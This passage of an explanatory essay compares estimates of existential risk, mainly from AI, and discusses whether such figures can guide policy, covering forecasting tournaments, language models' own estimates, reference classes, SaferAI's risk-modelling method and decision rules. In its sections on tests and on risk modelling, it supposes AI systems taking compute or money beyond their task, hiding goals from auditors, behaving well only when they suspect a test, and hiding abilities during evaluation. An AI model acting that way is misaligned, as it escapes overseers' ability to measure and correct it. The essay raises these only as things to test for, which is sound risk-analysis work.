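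The experts' baseline of 0.3% per year looks low compared with a rough count. Ord notes in his 2024 talk that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. If we count it as half an event in the 80 years since 1945, the rate is about 0.6% per year, twice the baseline. Half an event is very weak evidence, and laboratories have changed since 1945. Still, experts who estimated a lower rate needed a reason to think that people have become more careful, or that Covid-19 probably had a natural origin.

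### Can we compare the estimates?

| Estimate | Event | Period | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's book | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects | 100 years | Serious efforts that roughly halve the risk |
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction | To 2100 | Each forecaster decides |
| 2026 panel | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | To 2100 | Each forecaster decides |
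| Biological risk study | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Specified safeguards, present or absent |

Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the panel's median expert gave 10% for a catastrophe under rapid progress. The panel's event is much less severe, so the matching figures don't show agreement. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster thought a catastrophe from any cause was nine times as likely as extinction, and the median expert thought it was a little over three times as likely. If similar ratios held for AI, the panel's 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of 1% to 3%. Ord's figure also includes permanent disasters that leave survivors, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone.

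Other disagreements are too large for differing definitions to explain easily. Ord rates engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. There is no record of past extinctions from either hazard to settle the disagreement. Ord and the superforecasters must differ about what people are likely to do with these weapons, who would survive, or both.

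### What is agreement among AI models worth?

AI models now produce estimates of existential risk too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The question, taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, doesn't specify a time period or what people do to prevent either outcome.

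| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers are much closer together than the researchers' are, and newer models' answers are closer still. Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached their answers independently, which makes the agreement less impressive. They learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes published surveys and estimates. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or similar sources.

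Statisticians have a formula for how much linked answers are worth. If *n* answers have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

***n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)**

independent answers. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of 0.9, it is barely more than one. Nobody knows the true correlation, but adding another thousand models trained on similar text would hardly help in either case.

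More expensive models, which are usually more capable, produced higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7% among the cheapest models and 13% among the most expensive. This may be because more capable models assess the danger more accurately, because their training data included more writing by people who worry about it, or because their developers trained them differently. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates, but it raised the top of their plausible ranges.

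Kauk suggests testing whether models would give the same answers if developers kept published estimates out of their training data. If the models still gave estimates near 10%, they could not be repeating a published one. They might still share other assumptions from human writing, including about how people would respond, so a follow-up should ask for separate estimates with and without particular safeguards.

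## Should policy rely on such numbers, and what can replace a base rate?

A government that believes AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction will act very differently from one that believes the chance is 0.1%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely on neither figure, because nobody can support such numbers well enough to justify policies that cost people money or restrict their freedom.

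### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or a good track record. They think AI extinction has no usable reference class (see the first section). It also has no theory comparable to the physics that fills gaps in the asteroid record. Researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Some forecasters try something similar for AI by assuming that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less reliable than the physics of dust, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control the system.

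The remaining test is a forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't expose forecasters who overstate rare risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports less than 1%. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

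G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a share ε of all events. On those events, F's average advantage is also roughly ε under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. F's overall advantage is therefore about ε², or 0.0001. Luck has a much larger effect on the scores, shifting the average over *N* forecasts by about √(0.1/*N*). For this effect to shrink to ε², *N* has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is only about ε³, so *N* has to be of the order of a trillion.

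These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so chance affects their scores separately. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones, and most of the effect of chance cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every event in the test has a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that result had a probability of only 5% if the forecasts were right.

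Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate their case when they call this kind of bias "simply empirically undetectable". But their conclusion about AI still holds, because nobody can assemble 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, and a forecaster who judges rare earthquakes well may still judge AI badly.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, but no comparable penalty for saying 1% when the truth is one in a million.

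Modesty can inflate an estimate too. titotal imagines Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and has to guess the chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from publishing their models, the people who lose out are entitled to a better explanation than that some forecasters gave a figure of 3%. This is a good reason to demand arguments along with the numbers. But if the government allows a new technology, the people it puts at risk are also entitled to a better explanation than that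 nobody could prove it was dangerous.

### What happens if nobody gives a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, but they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase x-risk". Englander, in a comment on the essay, asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The question is fair, but it doesn't refute their claim, because we can know that something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. For example, we can know that brakes make a car safer without knowing how often it would crash. Anyone who claims that a policy would raise or lower the risk still has to defend that claim.

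*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that everyone who takes a position on AI policy has an implicit estimate. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vaguer forecast than giving a number. Numbers can also be vague. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Still, it is easier to check a number for consistency than a word.

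Putting numbers on risks can reveal inconsistencies that would go unnoticed in words such as "negligible" and "worrying". An example in the Metaculus reply shows this by accident. A sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and a worrier puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had thought the attack 80% likely, moves only from 10% to 10.2%. The sceptic's numbers, unlike the worrier's, are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a world with a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's original estimate.

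Some arguments for precaution need only a rough number. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* proposes that a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. To reject this, a critic must be confident that the chance is below 1%, or deny that 1% is enough. But the argument doesn't determine which precautions to take, and those could cost from a few million dollars to several trillion.

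A government choosing between precautions needs to know how much each would change the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this is unusually hard to estimate for AI. For climate change, researchers can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions and measure policies against it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

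### Why quiet years settle so little

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the February 2026 essay that discussed Bostrom's surgery and Yudkowsky's asteroid, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It accepts that people can assign probabilities to unprecedented events, and examines whether evidence would make reasonable people's probabilities converge. For asteroids it does, because everyone who tracks the same orbit gets nearly the same answer.

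Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone under a dangerous theory of AI and a 0.1% chance under a safe one. Neither theory predicts a catastrophe before superintelligence exists, so until then a year without one is equally likely under both and doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who starts by giving the dangerous theory a 10% chance puts the overall risk from superintelligence at 5.1%, while someone who starts at 90% puts it at 45%. Ten such years wouldn't change either estimate.

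Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data confine it to a range but can't narrow it to one value. In this example the range is 0.1% to 50%, and a person's estimate within it depends entirely on their initial beliefs. Quiet years would help a little if the dangerous theory predicted earlier trouble. If that theory implied a 1% risk every year and the safe theory 0.01%, about 230 quiet years would shift the odds tenfold toward the safe theory.

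The essay also points out that an existential catastrophe can be a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a limited time. Any practical test for such a loss will therefore misclassify some futures, such as a collapse that ends after a thousand years. Forecasters can avoid most of this difficulty by asking about something observable, such as a number of deaths, as the 2026 expert panel did.

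#### Which observations would separate the theories?

The essay proposes that both sides agree in advance on an event that would precede a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. If both sides accept that a catastrophe can't happen without this event, the probability of the catastrophe can't be higher than the probability of the event.

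Agreement about direction matters because people can read the same news in opposite ways, as in the essay's example of newly found software flaws. The table lists possible tests on which the two theories might make different predictions.

| Test | If AI is hard to control | If AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix a fault in one model, then check its more capable successors | The fault returns in subtler forms | The fix carries over |
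| Agents get a chance to take money or computing power that their task doesn't require | More capable agents take it more often | They rarely take it at any level |
| Researchers train a model to hide a goal, and auditors try to find it | Auditors fail more often as models improve | Auditors keep up |

Suppose both sides agree that a certain failure has a 30% chance of appearing in each new generation of models if the dangerous theory is true, and a 5% chance if the safe one is. Seeing the failure in one generation would favour the dangerous theory by 6 to 1. A generation without it would favour the safe theory by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. It would take eight such generations in a row to favour the safe theory by more than 10 to 1, which is slow but much faster than waiting 230 years.

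People who believe the dangerous theory may expect a sufficiently capable system to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Good behaviour on the second test is then about equally likely under both theories, so it proves little. The third test is more useful because the researchers know that the model is hiding something and can measure how often auditors miss it. Its usefulness still depends on whether a planted goal resembles one that arises on its own.

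If believers in the dangerous theory expect no warning signs before superintelligence, none of these tests can provide evidence against their view. They may still be right, but their estimate then depends on argument alone, and they should say so before the results come in.

### Trying several reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the reference classes proposed for AI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, instead collects as many as possible. He treats them as a starting point for estimating the effects of superhuman AI over 50 years, and expects people to adjust the estimate afterwards. His reason is that forecasters who start with a base rate tend to do better, even when the base rate feels wrong.

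| Reference class | What he counts | Average chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Species that die out after a more capable one arrives, such as large animals after humans spread | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions caused by inventions that seemed dangerous (none so far) | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, medicines and meat | 2.3% |
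| AI systems to date | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, bioterrorism and others | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The estimate is about 3.3% if newly dominant species and known extinction threats get equal weight, but 0.7% if the species get only a tenth of the weight.

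There is also a lot of choice within each class. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate for inventions depends on a starting belief and on the number of inventions counted. With the Jeffreys prior, used earlier for nuclear war, the estimate after *n* harmless inventions is 0.5/(*n* + 1). His lowest figure, 0.6%, corresponds to dividing history into 81 separate inventions, and his highest, 6.3%, to dividing the same history into about seven broad categories.

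The estimate also depends on the type of average. For newly dominant species, the ordinary average is 6.7%, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high values, is 0.5%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and the geometric mean in the class for current AI systems must be an error, because it is higher than the largest value in the class.

The exercise is still useful for showing what a person's estimate relies on. A high estimate requires believing that AI will be to humans roughly what humans were to mammoths, while a very low one requires believing that it belongs with asteroids and exploding stars, which have no goals and don't respond to what people do. People can argue about those comparisons more productively than about a bare 5%. However, the reference classes mostly concern what happens once superhuman AI exists, not whether anyone will build it.

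### Building an estimate from parts

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. They graded ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for policy, and none did well on all four. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on personal opinion.

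Simple calculations from historical data did poorly on everything except ease of use. A clear formula doesn't help much if its inputs are barely constrained. In one case, two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The model multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes control, so a disagreement of about 3,000-fold on each factor is enough to produce that gap.

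Beard and colleagues rated adapted scientific models, structured methods for questioning experts, and Bayesian networks, which map how the probability of each event depends on others, more highly, but all are hard to use. In a published reply, Seth Baum described a general trade-off in which better results take more work. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but answered that researchers could easily improve on both counts, since many don't explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty. Baum also pointed out that only some decisions require a probability, so analysts should start from the decision.

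#### SaferAI's method

The research organisation SaferAI has combined Bayesian networks with structured questioning of experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every stage, and the damage.
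3. Estimate each part without AI, using base rates where they exist.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI model can do, mainly its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, to get a range of possible damage.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a hundred criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. Each attack has three stages, with chances of success of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. That gives ten successful attacks a year, and at $2 million each they cause $20 million of damage. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, doubles each group's attempts, and raises the chances of success to 60%, 40% and 15%, there are 108 successful attacks a year and $216 million of damage. AI at most doubled any one factor, but the total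 damage is almost 11 times as large.

Unlike a single guess, a model has parts that other people can test. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and insurers see no change, something in it is wrong. To check the starting estimates, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only one expert, who may share the researchers' unintentional errors despite spotting the planted ones.

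They acknowledge that the method favours kinds of attack that have happened before, and probably understates the total when a few enormous losses account for most of the damage. It also leaves out some links between the parts, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. If an AI model hides its abilities during testing, every scenario that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk. A single risk model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work.

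The method's third step is the hardest to apply to existential risk. Cybercrime existed before AI, so analysts can start from its past frequency, but people could not have lost control of AI before it existed, so that risk has no equivalent starting point. Murray and colleagues hope to extend the method to such cases, but acknowledge that the idea of a baseline doesn't directly apply to them. Most of the numbers for those scenarios would again be judgements.

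| Approach | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several reference classes | Past cases that are at least loosely similar | The choice of weights determines the answer |
| Base rates for steps, plus a modelled change | Records for each step, and experts who can judge AI's effect | It misses new routes to disaster and causes that several steps share |
| Conditional forecasts | A precise condition, such as a particular safeguard | Other things may change along with the condition |
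| A range | Ends that people can defend | It may be too wide to guide a choice, or too narrow to be honest |
| A decision that works across the range | A list of options, and an estimate of what each achieves | Some choices have no option that works everywhere |

These approaches work better together. For instance, a conditional forecast can estimate the effect of a safeguard, and a range can cover the steps for which nobody has data.

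### Choosing a policy when the risk is between 0.1% and 10%

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. We can check how far this gets a government that knows only that the chance of an AI catastrophe is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. Assume that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. A policy is worthwhile if the risk is higher than

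**cost of the policy ÷ (share of the risk it removes × $100 trillion)**

The costs and effects in the table are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit if risk is 0.1% | Benefit if risk is 10% | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and incident reports | $2 billion | 5% | $5 billion | $500 billion | 0.04% |
| One-year pause in building larger models | $500 billion | 20% | $20 billion | $2 trillion | 2.5% |
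| Five-year pause | $5 trillion | 30% | $30 billion | $3 trillion | 17% |

Two of the three decisions are the same anywhere in the range. Outside testing is worth doing even if the risk is only 0.1%, so people whose estimates differ a hundredfold can all support it. The five-year pause isn't worth doing even if the risk is 10%. Only the decision on the one-year pause depends on where the risk falls in the range, so it is the only one a better estimate could change.

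The other inputs matter just as much. If the one-year pause removed 5% of the risk instead of 20%, it would be worthwhile only above 10%, and the range would rule it out. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions, no probability could justify it. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put the loss a thousand times higher, and both pauses would then be worthwhile even at 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes the probability irrelevant. If the loss is large enough, any nonzero risk leads to the same decision, so the debate is about how to value the future.

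#### When the range doesn't settle it

One rule for such cases is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what you get and what you could have had. If the government pauses for a year and the risk was only 0.1%, it has wasted $480 billion. If it doesn't pause and the risk was 10%, it has missed a net gain of $1.5 trillion. The rule therefore favours the pause. But if the top of the range were below 4.9%, the rule would favour not pausing, so people who disagree about the probability may still disagree about what to do.

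A government can also prepare for a pause and carry it out only if an agreed warning sign appears. Suppose the preparations cost $5 billion, and the sign has an 80% chance of appearing in time if the risk is 10%, but a 5% chance if the risk is 0.1%. The average regret is then about $305 billion at the higher risk and $29 billion at the lower one. Both are below the $480 billion that the government could waste by pausing immediately. Preparation loses this advantage if the sign has less than about a 68% chance of appearing in time when the risk is 10%. This approach therefore depends on finding a warning that comes early enough, which is the same problem as finding observations that separate the two theories.

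Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, write in their essay *Radical Optionality* that too much regulation could forfeit the benefits of AI, while too little could be disastrous for public safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society more resilient and treating reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, there may be little time to build resilience.

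The two camps still agree on some policies. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade support openness from developers, independent audits, and government capacity to track AI progress. These policies resemble the first row of the table and would provide evidence about which camp is right.

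Governments may not adopt such measures, even if people agree on them and they are worthwhile at every probability in the range, because other policies can be easier to pass. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society.
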